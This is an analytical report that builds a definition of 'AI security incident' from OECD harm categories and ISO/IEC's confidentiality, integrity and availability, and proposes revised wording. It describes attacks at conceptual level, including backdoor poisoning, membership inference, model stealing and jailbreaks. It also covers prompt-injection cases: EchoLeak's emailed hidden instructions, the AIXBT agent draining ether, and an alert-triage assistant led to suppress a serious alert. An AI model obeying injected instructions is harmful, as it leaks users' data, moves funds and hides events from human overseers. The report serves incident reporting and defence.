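# Defining an AI security incident: the OECD definition of AI incidents combined with confidentiality, integrity and availability

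## What the OECD means by an AI incident and ISO by security

An artificial intelligence (AI) security incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system loses some of its protection and harm follows. People have slipped malicious software past AI-based detectors, reverse-engineered other companies' models and planted misleading material for search engines to pick up. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) lists such cases and proposes a definition for them. The definition takes its list of harms from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and its idea of security from the standards organisations ISO and IEC. Neither source was written specifically for AI security incidents, and the two use the word "incident" differently.

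Where a law obliges companies to report incidents, the definition of an incident determines which events they must report. It also determines what a database counts. In July 2026, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor held more than 16,600 entries, and AIRD, a database that covers only AI security, held more than 2,000, according to Bieringer and colleagues. Scope explains only part of that gap, because the OECD's monitor also collects news reports in real time. The definition affects who hears about an event, too. A report that identifies the exact model and its suppliers can reach other organisations that run the same model, while an event that nobody classifies as an incident may never become known outside the company where it happened. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* puts another reason first, which is that regulators in different countries can work together on a risk only if they mean the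 same thing by the word.

### The OECD's scale, from hazard to disaster

The OECD published its definitions in May 2024. As Perset and Aranda (2024) set them out in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, an AI incident is an "event, circumstance or ..." in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four groups of harm:

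- (a) injury to a person or a group of people, or harm to their health;
- (b) disruption to the management and running of critical infrastructure;
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that safeguard fundamental rights, workers' rights and intellectual property;
- (d) damage to property, to communities or to the environment.

The definition refers to AI systems, which the OECD distinguishes from AI models. An AI model is a mathematical construct that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence the physical or virtual world. It contains one or more models and the software and hardware around them. A chatbot system, for example, includes a language model, user accounts, filters and a store of past conversations. If a bug in the account software shows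 one customer's conversations to another, the system has failed even if the model worked correctly. Bieringer and colleagues adopt the distinction so that a report can record whether an exploit stayed within the model or involved the larger system.

The wording before the list of harms is broad. "Development" covers harm that occurs before deployment. Perset and Aranda give the example of a company that infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary information. "Use" includes misuse, intentional or not, and uses the system wasn't designed for, so a fraudster can cause an AI incident with a system that works correctly. "Series of events" allows for small incidents that add up to a serious one. The definition states no limit on "indirectly".

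An AI hazard is defined like an AI incident, except that the harm has not happened and the development, use or malfunction of the system "could plausibly lead" to an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, and AI-related risks to the extent that they could end in an incident. The source of a hazard may lie in a system's design, its training or the setting in which people operate it. Perset and Aranda set no threshold for "plausibly", so much of the classification is left to the judgment of whoever does it.

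Severity then divides both categories further:

| Term | What it takes |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | An AI incident could plausibly follow |
| Serious AI hazard | A serious AI incident or an AI disaster could plausibly follow |
| AI incident | At least one of the four groups of harm has occurred |
| Serious AI incident | A death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious violation of rights; or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
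| AI disaster | A serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources |

Every disaster is therefore also a serious incident, and every serious incident is also an incident. How bad an incident must be to count as "serious" depends on context, and Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide. Disruption of infrastructure, as listed in the table, has to be serious *and* irreversible, so a week-long power cut from which the grid fully recovers would not qualify under that item. It would have to qualify under another, such as deaths or serious damage to property.

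The paper's annex uses "harm" to cover both actual harm and the risk of harm. Applying that usage to the definition of an incident would remove the distinction between an incident and a hazard. But the body of the paper is clear enough that an incident means actual harm, and this report keeps that meaning.

### Where the OECD's wording came from

The OECD's secretariat presented a first working definition of an AI incident to national delegates in November 2022, and the organisation set up an expert group on AI incidents in January 2023. The group worked mainly from a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments from AI and other fields, published as the OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*. Most of the frameworks in the review define incidents by potential harm, actual harm or both. The OECD's distinction between hazards and incidents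 follows the same split between potential and actual harm.

A closer source for the four groups of harm is the definition of a "serious incident" in the European Union's AI Act, which was then still a draft. Perset and Aranda reprint the version that the European Parliament adopted on 13 March 2024, one day before an OECD committee approved their paper. It also has four items: death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Without the word "serious", these items make up most of the OECD's list, which adds groups of people, communities, human rights in general, and labour and intellectual property rights. The OECD drew on the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation for its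 definition of "disaster".

So the OECD's terms come largely from product safety, fundamental rights law and disaster relief, where people naturally ask who was hurt and how badly. The annex also mentions cybersecurity problems as one source of harm to critical infrastructure, but an event can meet the definition whether or not anyone broke into a system.

The 2024 paper calls its definitions preliminary, but *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats the definitions of incident and hazard without changing their substance. It uses them as the basis of a framework for both voluntary and mandatory reporting.

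### What ISO means by security

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. With the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), it publishes the ISO/IEC 27000 family of standards for managing the security of an organisation's information. For years the first standard, ISO/IEC 27000, was also the glossary for the rest. Bieringer and colleagues cite its fifth edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2018), which defines 77 terms.

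That edition defines information security as preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Security specialists call these three properties the CIA triad. Confidentiality means not making information available or disclosing it to unauthorised people, entities or processes. Integrity is the "property of accuracy and completeness". Availability means that an authorised party can access and use the information on demand. A note adds that other properties, such as authenticity and reliability, "can also be involved".

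The best-known attacks on AI can be sorted by which part of the triad they affect. In evasion, an attacker alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it, as when a criminal edits malware until the detector lets it through. This compromises the integrity of the output. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data and so compromises the integrity of the model itself. In model stealing, the attacker breaches the model's confidentiality by sending it enough queries to build a working copy from its answers. Membership inference breaches the confidentiality of the training data, because the attacker works out from the model's behaviour whether a particular person's record was in it. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system carries them out as if its user had given them. This compromises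 integrity, and also confidentiality if the instructions are to send private files somewhere.

A vulnerability is a weakness of an asset, or of a control (a measure that modifies risk), that a threat can exploit. It exists whether or not anyone has exploited it. An information security event is an identified state of a system, service or network that indicates a possible breach of policy or failure of controls, or a previously unknown situation that may matter for security. An information security incident is one or more unwanted or unexpected events with a "significant probability of compromising business operations and threatening information security".

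A burst of failed logins is an event. The cause may be an employee who forgot a password. If an attacker is trying a list of stolen passwords and one has just worked, the event is an incident.

### The edition in force

In July 2026 ISO and IEC replaced the 2018 edition with a sixth, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), which is an overview of the family of standards and no longer primarily a glossary. In *ISO/IEC 27000*, the consultancy IsecT (2026) counts 12 defined terms in the new edition. The final draft of March 2026 also has 12, including information security, confidentiality, integrity and availability, which are worded as they were in 2018. The draft omits the note about authenticity and reliability, as well as the definitions of vulnerability, information security event and information security incident.

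Either edition can be cited for confidentiality, integrity and availability, but the definition of "vulnerability" that Bieringer and colleagues take from the 2018 text has no counterpart in the edition that replaced it. IsecT notes that the official definitions remain available in ISO's online terminology database.

The working definitions of event and incident are now in a separate standard on incident management, ISO/IEC 27035-1, the current edition of which is ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). (It too refers readers to ISO/IEC 27000 for other vocabulary. The reference is undated, so by the standard's own rule it means the latest edition, which has the short list.) ISO/IEC 27035-1 defines an event as an occurrence that indicates a possible breach of information security or failure of controls, and an incident as related and identified events that "can harm an organization's assets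 or compromise its operations".

The new definition seems to set a lower threshold than the 2018 one. "Significant probability" has become "can", and the risk may now be to assets or operations, where the old text required a risk to both operations and information security. Some threshold remains, since according to the standard not every event is an incident, and an event does not necessarily mean that an attack succeeded or that confidentiality, integrity or availability was compromised. The cause of an incident can be deliberate, accidental or environmental, such as a flood.

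ISO and IEC use another term, information security *breach*, for damage that has actually occurred. *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC 27002, 2022), their catalogue of controls, defines a breach as a compromise of security that leads to the undesired destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of protected information, or to undesired access to it. Even this definition covers only damage to information, not what happens afterwards to the people whom the information concerns.

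### Damage done and protection lost

The OECD defines an AI incident by harm that has occurred and that an AI system caused. These ISO and IEC definitions contain no list of harms, and instead define an incident by a loss, or possible loss, of protection that could harm an organisation. The OECD's list covers harm to individuals, communities and the environment, while ISO's incident concerns the organisation's own assets and operations.

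The difference suits the purposes of the two definitions. A security team needs to call an event an incident while there is still time to shut the intruder out, so a definition that required proof of harm would be useless to it. Policymakers who want to learn which AI systems harm people need to know that someone was actually harmed.

Suppose a bank's AI system turns down women for credit more often than equally creditworthy men, in breach of discrimination law. Nobody has tampered with the system, and it is running as its developers built it. This is an AI incident under the OECD's definition because it falls under harm (c). A security team would find nothing to respond to unless it interpreted "accuracy" in the definition of integrity very broadly.

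Suppose a manufacturer leaves the weights of a fault-detection model (the numbers that training produced, and in effect the model itself) on an open server for an hour, and the logs show that nobody downloaded them. Confidentiality in ISO's sense has still failed, because the company made the weights available to unauthorised people, and the security team would reasonably record an incident. Under the OECD's definitions, it is a near miss and therefore at most a hazard. Merging the team's log with a database of AI incidents would mix near misses with events that caused harm, such as injuries.

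Some events are both AI incidents under the OECD definition and breaches of security as ISO defines it. If an attacker poisons the training data of a hospital's triage system, and the system then sends urgent cases to the back of the queue, the system has lost its integrity and patients have been harmed. Bieringer and colleagues use the term "AI security incident" only for such events.

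## The combined definition, clause by clause

The definition began as part of a reporting form. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents*, set out what a report on an attack against an AI system should contain, and first had to decide which events the form covered. They found that existing databases of AI incidents don't require the information needed to work out whether another AI system has the same weakness. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the established catalogue of software flaws, isn't enough either, because it records weaknesses, mostly in code. The weaknesses of AI models are often well known, but information about how attackers exploit them in practice is missing. The form is for companies, researchers and the market surveillance authorities that check products on sale.

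In the 2026 wording, an AI security incident is an "event, circumstance, or series of events" that meets two conditions. The security condition is that "the confidentiality, integrity, or availability of an AI system is affected". The harm condition is that the event "leads to any of the following harms", and the OECD's four groups follow. (The first version, from December 2024, also covered systems that were only "potentially affected".)

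| Clause | OECD: AI incident | 2026 wording: AI security incident |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of thing it is | Event, circumstance or series of events | The same |
| How AI comes into it | "development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" | Confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system is affected |
| Link to the harm | "directly or indirectly leads to" | "leads to" |
| Harm | Four groups, (a) to (d) | The same four |

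### What changes between the two texts

The opening words are the OECD's, and the phrase "series of events" is useful for security. AI agents are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an incident with an agent unfolds across a sequence of reasoning steps, uses of tools and reads from memory. Suppose an attacker plants a false payment instruction in an agent's memory in March, and the agent acts on it in June. The compromise happens in March and the harm in June, so the two events meet both conditions only when they are treated as one series.

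The definition gives no rule for where a series of events ends. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an unsolved question about AI incidents in general. If one flawed model harms the customers of forty companies, a database could reasonably record one incident or forty.

The list of harms also comes word for word from the OECD definition, apart from the American spelling of "labor", so it keeps any ambiguities in the original.

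Bieringer and colleagues make the large change in the second row of the table, where they replace "development, use or malfunction" with the security condition. This excludes every harm that an AI system causes while its security is intact. A fraudster who clones a voice with a speech generator has caused an AI incident in the OECD's sense, but not an AI security incident, because the generator's security is intact. When a fraud involves two AI systems, the classification can depend on which one a report describes. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI website, mentions a case in China in which someone allegedly used face-swapping software to get past facial recognition and commit financial fraud. The face-swapping software worked as its makers intended, so if the case is an AI security incident, it is because the recognition system accepted a false face.

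The 2026 text, like the 2024 one, omits the words "directly or indirectly", but the sensible reading is that indirect harm still counts. Most AI systems produce predictions or recommendations, which usually hurt people only when someone acts on them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains the duty to report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act, gives examples of indirect harm. In one, a system misreads a medical image, a physician relies on the result and the patient gets the wrong treatment. If "leads to" covered only direct harm, an attacker could sabotage that system and injure patients without causing an AI security incident. It would be better to restore "directly or indirectly" to the definition.

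The 2026 definition also changes what leads to harm, from the development, use or malfunction of the AI system in the OECD's definition to the event. This change is less visible but has larger consequences.

### Both definitions in logical form

The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let *e* be an event, circumstance or series of events, and let *h* be a harm. The OECD's definition is then:

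AI incident(*e*) ⇔ ∃*x* ∃*h* [ D(*x*, *e*) ∧ L(*h*) ∧ (*x* ⇝ *h*) ]

The 2026 wording is:

AI security incident(*e*) ⇔ ∃*c* ∃*h* [ K(*c*, *e*) ∧ L(*h*) ∧ (*e* ⇝ *h*) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- ⇔ is "if and only if", ∃ is "there is at least one" and ∧ is "and".
- D(*x*, *e*) means that *x* is an instance of the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems, and that *x* is part of *e*.
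- K(*c*, *e*) means that *c* is a compromise, i.e. a loss of an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and that *c* is part of *e*.
- L(*h*) means that *h* belongs to one of the four groups of harm.
- ⇝ is "leads to", directly or through any number of steps.

Under the first line, *e* is an AI incident if it contains some development, use or malfunction of AI that leads to a listed harm. Under the second, *e* is an AI security incident if it contains a compromise of an AI system and *e* leads to a listed harm. The second line only requires the compromise *c* and the harm *h* to belong to the same event, so *c* does not have to lead to *h*.

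### Is every AI security incident also an AI incident?

*When it comes to AI incidents* asserts that "all security incidents are harm events", though not the reverse. If "harm event" means only an event with a listed harm, this is true of the 2026 wording by definition. The more useful claim is that every AI security incident is also an AI incident in the OECD's sense, because the post later proposes that AI security reporting could extend the OECD's framework.

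The formulas show when that claim holds. Take any AI security incident. It contains a compromise *c*, and it leads to a listed harm *h*. It is certain to be an AI incident as well if two further things are true:

1. The compromise *c* is itself a development, use or malfunction of an AI system.
2. The compromise *c* leads to *h*.

With both in place, *c* can stand in for *x* in the first formula, and the event satisfies the OECD's definition.

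Many attacks clearly meet the OECD definition. In another case from the same post, someone allegedly entered fraudulent prompts through the dashboard of AIXBT, an AI trading agent, which then transferred 55.5 ether (a cryptocurrency) out of a wallet. Entering the prompts was misuse of the agent, which the OECD counts as use. The prompts led to the loss, and Perset and Aranda class financial harm as harm to property, so the event is an AI incident on any reading of the definition.

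Losses of integrity and availability will usually meet the first requirement, because a system that gives wrong answers or none is malfunctioning in the ordinary sense of the word. The European Commission's examples of incidents or malfunctions include misclassifications and temporary downtime. Losses of confidentiality are harder to fit under this requirement, because a model can work perfectly while someone copies it.

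### Stolen weights that nobody uses

Suppose an intruder breaks into a developer's storage and copies the weights of a model that analyzes X-rays. The intruder never runs, sells or publishes the model, but a hospital group that had paid for exclusive access cancels its contract when it hears of the theft. This meets both conditions of the 2026 wording, because the developer has lost money, which is a listed harm, and the weights have reached someone with no right to them.

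It is much less clear that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to the loss. The model could not have been stolen if the developer had not built it, but "leads to" must require more than that. Otherwise, a lorry crash that destroyed a medical AI device during delivery would also be an AI incident, because the device had to be developed before it could be destroyed.

Whether the theft was a "malfunction" depends on what counts as part of the AI system. The model worked, but the control on access to a file failed, and an AI system includes the software and hardware around its models. If the intruder took the weights from the server that runs the product, one can fairly say that the AI system malfunctioned. That claim is hard to justify if the weights came from a backup drive in an office.

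The best reply, that "use" includes misuse and that the owner surely did not intend the model to be copied without permission, works well for only one kind of theft. An attacker who rebuilds a model by sending it thousands of queries is using the system for a purpose its owner would forbid. An intruder who copies a file gets no output from the model and need not even know what it does. Calling that copying "misuse of the AI system" treats anything done to a system as a use of it. The ISO/IEC definition of an attack, which Pustozerova and colleagues adopt from the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, lists stealing an asset and making unauthorised use of it as separate acts. The OECD isn't bound by ISO's vocabulary, but the distinction is natural.

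Some readers interpret the OECD's text more broadly. Pustozerova and colleagues summarise an AI incident as a harmful event "involving an AI system". A theft of weights involves one, but so does the lorry crash. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) observes that the OECD's harms, as written, include breaches of intellectual property. That is right, and it helps a theft of weights meet the harm condition, but the harm must still result from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, which is missing here.

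The OECD's text therefore leaves the case open, and the answer can depend on where the developer kept the file. Some reporting rules avoid the problem by explicitly naming the theft of weights, but they treat it very differently. Sidhu and colleagues write that California's SB 53 covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, only if death or bodily injury results, so the X-ray theft would not be covered even if the model were a frontier model. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the EU's reporting template for the most capable general-purpose models treats exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach that must be reported within five days.

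The definitions may not apply if an intruder attacks before the developer has built a product, because both refer to AI systems and newly trained weights are only a model. The OECD definition can still cover the attack because it includes the "development" of a system. The 2026 definition doesn't include that word, but the reporting form lets users record that an incident happened during design and development, so Bieringer and colleagues presumably mean to include such incidents.

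Standards that use both definitions could be inconsistent on this point. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026), a specification from a European standards organisation, keeps the OECD's wording for "incident" and lists a separate third part for security. If that part adopted the 2026 wording, a report of stolen weights could be valid under part three but describe something that isn't an incident under part one.

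### Ransomware in a hospital

The second requirement isn't met in a more ordinary case. Criminals encrypt a hospital's network, so the laboratory can't send results, doctors can't open patient records, and ambulances have to go elsewhere. Late treatment harms several patients. The attack also takes down a small AI tool that suggests physiotherapy appointment times. Receptionists book the appointments by telephone for a week, and nobody is worse off without the tool.

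Read literally, the 2026 wording makes this an AI security incident. The scheduling tool was unavailable to the people entitled to use it, so the security condition is met. The harm condition is also met, even though the injuries had nothing to do with the tool, because the wording requires only that the *event* lead to harm, and this one led to injury.

Under the OECD's definition, the attack is not an AI incident, at least on these facts, because the only AI system involved malfunctioned without hurting anyone. This is a clearer counterexample than the stolen weights because it doesn't depend on the meaning of "use".

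Reporting rules have to work for people who are cautious, in a hurry or paid to find loopholes, even if no sensible person would file the hospital's report under AI. The error would grow as more organisations added minor AI tools to their networks, because more ordinary ransomware attacks would meet the definition. A rising count of AI security incidents would then partly reflect how common AI had become. Bieringer and colleagues say they wrote their definitions to avoid confusion between general security incidents and AI-specific ones, but the literal text allows that confusion.

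Their form would also exclude the hospital case because it has a field for evidence that someone purposely targeted the AI system's security, and the criminals in this example didn't know that the scheduling tool existed. But the definition doesn't require such evidence, and using intent to exclude the hospital case would also exclude accidents in which a failure of the AI system did hurt people.

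### Repairing the causal link

A small change is enough:

> An AI security incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which a compromise of an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of the four groups of harm.

In the formula, *e* ⇝ *h* becomes *c* ⇝ *h*. The definition now includes the second requirement, so whether every AI security incident is an AI incident depends only on the first, that is, on whether a compromise always counts as development, use or malfunction.

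Applying the new wording requires a test for "leads to". The European Commission's draft guidance offers one, which lawyers call the but-for test. An incident or malfunction caused a harm if, without it, the harm would not have come about "in its concrete form". This test excludes the hospital case, because the rest of the attack would have harmed the same patients even without the scheduling tool's outage. It includes the stolen weights, because the customer would have had no reason to cancel if the X-ray model had not been copied. The test is safer here than it was with "development", because it is applied to a particular mishap rather than to the existence of an AI system.

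The combined definition should leave out the guidance's limit on causation, which covers only systems in their intended use or in "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and excludes incidents that result from wrong and unexpected use by the system's users. In a definition of security incidents, this limit would lead to arguments over whether each new attack was foreseeable, though it may suit a rule about what manufacturers are responsible for.

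### What a reporter would have to prove

The literal wording requires a reporter to establish that an AI system was compromised and that harm followed from the event. The corrected wording is harder to apply because the reporter also has to show what would have happened otherwise.

That is easy for the scheduling tool but harder for an AI tool that flags likely strokes on brain scans. If a stroke patient gets treatment ninety minutes late, somebody has to work out whether the missing flag mattered. They need to know when the scan was taken, how quickly the tool normally raised an alert, when a radiologist looked at the image unprompted, and how long the laboratory outage delayed treatment. The criminals may have encrypted some of these records.

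The but-for test can also give the wrong answer when two failures coincide. If the missing flag and the laboratory outage would each have caused the full ninety-minute delay alone, removing either one would not shorten the delay, so neither counts as a cause under the test. The words "in its concrete form" help if the two together made the delay longer. Otherwise the definition would need a weaker verb, such as "contributes to", which is easier to prove but would also include compromises that made very little difference.

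The knowledge is also often split between organizations. The company that sold the stroke tool has its logs, and the hospital knows what happened to the patient. Bieringer and colleagues accept that harm may be difficult to establish, depending on the reporter's role, and suggest leaving the question to a committee or an internal risk management team. Early feedback on their form was that it is bureaucratic and includes questions reporters can't answer. The form has one field for the resulting harm and another for the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability, but none for whether that effect caused the harm. The repaired definition would require such a field, which would be one of the hardest to fill in.

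Causation is even harder to show with agents, because an investigator needs logs to trace the steps between a planted memory and a harmful action. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, a period that may end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built up gradually.

Article 73 of the AI Act, which ETSI reprints, suggests a way to keep the burden tolerable. A provider of a high-risk system must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the serious incident "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and it may file an incomplete report first. The same standard would work here, provided that it applies only to the link and the harm has actually happened. It belongs in the reporting rule rather than in the definition. The hospital could then report the stroke tool's outage on reasonable suspicion,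 and withdraw the report if the logs later showed that the radiologist had opened the scan before the tool would have flagged it.

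## When an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability is affected

ISO and IEC defined confidentiality, integrity and availability for information in general, and the combined definition applies them to systems that produce information by inference. Confidentiality and availability apply fairly well to these systems. Integrity is the hardest to apply, because ISO defines it as accuracy and completeness, and AI systems are often inaccurate even when nobody has tampered with them.

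### Confidentiality: weights, data, prompts and conversations

An AI system has at least four kinds of secrets: the weights, the training data, the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a language model) and the users' conversations. All four can leak like any file if an intruder copies them or an employee leaves a server open. They can also leak through the system's answers. ETSI's *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) notes that a trained model encodes information about its training data, and that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the model.

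Membership inference reveals whether a record was in a model's training data. It works because training lowers the model's loss, a number that measures its error, on the examples it learns from. In the simplest version that the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes, the attacker concludes that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below the average loss on training examples. If a clinic trained the model on its patients' records, the attacker learns that a particular person was a patient there. NIST notes that cryptographic methods can hide the data throughout training, but that the finished model may still reveal it.

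Model stealing fits ISO's wording less well. Each of the model's answers goes to a customer who is entitled to read it, so no single answer is an unauthorised disclosure. The attacker also does not usually get the original weights. According to NIST, researchers have shown that exact extraction is impossible, and the attacker instead builds a different model that performs about as well. NIST still classes this as a compromise, which seems right, since a competitor now has what the owner was trying to keep. Applying the definition here means treating thousands of authorised answers, taken together, as an unauthorised disclosure.

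EchoLeak, a flaw disclosed in June 2025, put internal data at risk in companies that used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads emails and documents. Security researchers at Aim Labs showed that an outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee. When Copilot later retrieved the email to answer a question, it could send internal information to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

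### Availability: access to a working service

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek restricted new registrations, citing large-scale malicious attacks on its services. Attackers can do this to any website, and they don't need to know anything about the model. Energy-latency attacks are more specific to AI. The attacker sends inputs that make the model do far more computation than usual, which slows the service for everyone else. According to NIST, the attacker only needs to be able to send queries.

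Availability in ISO's sense requires a system to be usable as well as accessible, so it can overlap with integrity. For example, if an attacker poisons a spam filter until it discards half of all legitimate mail, the filter is still running but is no longer usable. ETSI treats degraded performance as a loss of integrity and, if the degradation is significant enough, as a loss of availability too. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a 2016 survey of attacks and defences, likewise describes attacks on the two properties as closely related in goal and method. The overlap hardly matters for deciding whether an event is an AI security incident, because the definition requires only one of the properties to be affected. It matters more for statistics, since two analysts could record the same incident under different properties.

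ETSI extends availability further to include what it calls reputational compromise, in which an attacker damages trust in an AI system until an organisation decides to stop using it. Under ISO's wording this is not a loss of availability, because the system still works on demand.

### Integrity: training data, weights, inputs and outputs

Some attacks require an attacker to tamper with an AI system at more than one point. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds a pattern to some of the training samples, such as a small sticker on pictures of stop signs, and the model learns to misclassify anything that carries it. The model behaves normally until the attacker puts the same pattern on a real input. The damage is hard to reverse. A company can restore an altered database from a backup, but according to ETSI, removing the effect of malicious data from a trained model takes significant retraining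 and large amounts of reliable data.

The March 2025 theft from the trading agent AIXBT affected the agent's inputs and outputs. Fraudulent prompts made it pay, so the attacker didn't need to change its weights.

Each of these attacks has a culprit, and researchers' definitions also include one. Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017), which Bieringer and colleagues cite for the use of the triad in AI, describes violations of integrity, availability and privacy as possible goals of an attacker. NIST defines an integrity violation as "deliberate interference" that forces a system to misperform against its intended objectives. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists incorrect and biased predictions as results of integrity attacks, but only when someone has manipulated or corrupted the model.

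ISO's definition of integrity doesn't mention an attacker or interference. Bieringer and colleagues take the triad partly from this research but word it as ISO does, so their definition leaves out deliberate interference. The other half of NIST's definition, about intended objectives, is also easy to leave out. In slides about the report, Vassilev, one of its authors, shortens an integrity violation to "Cause incorrect model output", which makes accuracy the measure of integrity.

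### A misdiagnosis with no attacker

An example in the reporting form by Bieringer and colleagues shows the problem. In the field on the attacker's intent, the sample answer for "no" describes a system that gave a wrong output because it had never been trained on "Disease B", which the user didn't know.

If the output was a diagnosis, and a patient's health suffered because it led to the wrong treatment, the harm condition is met. The security condition is also met, because the form's field on security impact lists a wrong result or a bias under integrity. The definition and the form together therefore make the misdiagnosis an AI security incident. Yet the paper says that recording the attacker's intent is meant to ensure that an event is an AI security incident *as defined*. The definition doesn't mention intent, so recording it casts doubt on a case that meets the definition.

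Bias falls under integrity on the form, so by the same reasoning, the case of the bank that turns down creditworthy women would go to the security team.

The best defence of the wording is that reporters fill in the integrity field only after an event has qualified as an incident, so "wrong result" describes what an attack did and isn't a test of whether there was one. The field's own example supports this, because in it someone had manipulated samples so that the system classified them as vehicles. Recording symptoms is also sensible. ETSI warns that data poisoning is hard to identify and may show up as a bias that the original data didn't have, so a biased output may be the first sign of an attack. But if the field doesn't define integrity, the only definition left is ISO's "accuracy and completeness", which a wrong diagnosis fails because it isn't accurate.

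The harm condition doesn't solve the problem either. It excludes harmless mistakes, such as a chatbot getting the date of a battle wrong, but still includes every mistake that hurts someone. The OECD's definition of an AI incident already covers those malfunctions, and the security condition was supposed to narrow that definition.

A third defence is that a system that never learned about Disease B wasn't "affected", because security is the *preservation* of integrity and the system had no accuracy on that disease to preserve. ISO doesn't support so narrow a reading. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft of the current edition says that an organisation can suffer if information "lacks or loses integrity", so information can apparently lack integrity from the start. ETSI's ontology classes incomplete data as a form of information loss, but it does so in a list of attacks, so it doesn't seem to cover the missing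 cases of Disease B, which nobody removed.

Even if "affected" did require a change, models can get worse without interference. A diagnostic model trained on last year's patients may become less accurate as a disease changes or a hospital buys new scanners, a process known as data drift. Its accuracy has then been affected. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) recommends that operators analyse their logs for anomalies and breaches, and lists both drift and poisoning as possible causes. This is good advice for monitoring because drift and poisoning can look alike, but a definition has to separate them.

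### Three readings of integrity

"Integrity" could mean that the outputs are accurate, that nobody has changed the system without authorisation, or that the system behaves within its intended purpose. The misdiagnosis and two attacks on language models are test cases for these readings.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer has trained or instructed it to refuse, such as working instructions for a bomb. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) gives an example of indirect prompt injection involving an assistant that sorts security alerts. The assistant retrieves a text containing instructions from an attacker, who has not stolen a password or changed a database. It follows the instructions instead of treating them as evidence and downgrades a serious alert, which therefore never reaches a human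 analyst.

| Is integrity affected? | Misdiagnosis of Disease B | Jailbreak with working instructions | Injection that downgrades an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate output | Yes | No | Yes |
| No unauthorised change | No | No | No, unless it alters something stored |
| Behaviour within the intended purpose | Depends on the stated purpose | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but only if someone manipulated the system | No | Yes | Yes |

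If integrity means accuracy, the jailbroken chatbot's integrity is intact when its bomb instructions work and fails when it gets the chemistry wrong, even though the public is then safer. This reading includes the misdiagnosis but excludes the working bomb instructions, which is roughly backwards. Accuracy also has little meaning for many generative AI outputs, such as poems or pictures.

Reading integrity as freedom from unauthorised change classifies the misdiagnosis correctly and is probably closest to what a database administrator means by the word. It covers poisoned data, altered weights and edited system prompts, as well as accidents such as a disk error that corrupts the weights. But it excludes evasion, because a criminal who edits their own malware to get it past a detector changes nothing in the detector. It also excludes most indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker writes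 instructions on a web page they control and the assistant fetches the page as its developers intended. Even if the text a model is working from counts as part of the system, the system is supposed to take in text from strangers. The attacker lacks only permission to give it orders, and that restriction comes from what the system is for.

The remaining option is the system's intended purpose. Allahbakhsh and colleagues use this idea to redefine penetration in security testing as inducing AI behaviour that violates an operational objective, such as sorting alerts correctly. This approach covers both attacks on language models, because providers don't deploy alert sorters to hide serious alerts or chatbots to explain how to make bombs.

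However, the purpose reading on its own again counts ordinary malfunctions as security incidents. If the provider sold the diagnostic tool for all lung diseases and Disease B is one of them, the tool has failed at its purpose and the misdiagnosis is a security incident. If the manual excludes Disease B, the doctor used the tool outside its purpose, and it is unclear whether the misdiagnosis counts. The classification would then depend on how the provider worded the manual.

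Allahbakhsh and colleagues avoid this by counting a model error as a penetration only if there is also a feasible path for an adversary and an explicit threat model, which states what the adversary can do. NIST's definition similarly combines deliberate interference with intended objectives. Both definitions exclude the misdiagnosis because they require manipulation, and both use the purpose to judge whether the manipulation succeeded.

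No reading covers everything that integrity should protect, since corrupted weights need no manipulator and evasion changes nothing in the system. A workable version combines two of them:

> An AI system's integrity is affected when someone alters its data, weights, code or instructions without authorisation, or manipulates the system into behaving outside its intended purpose.

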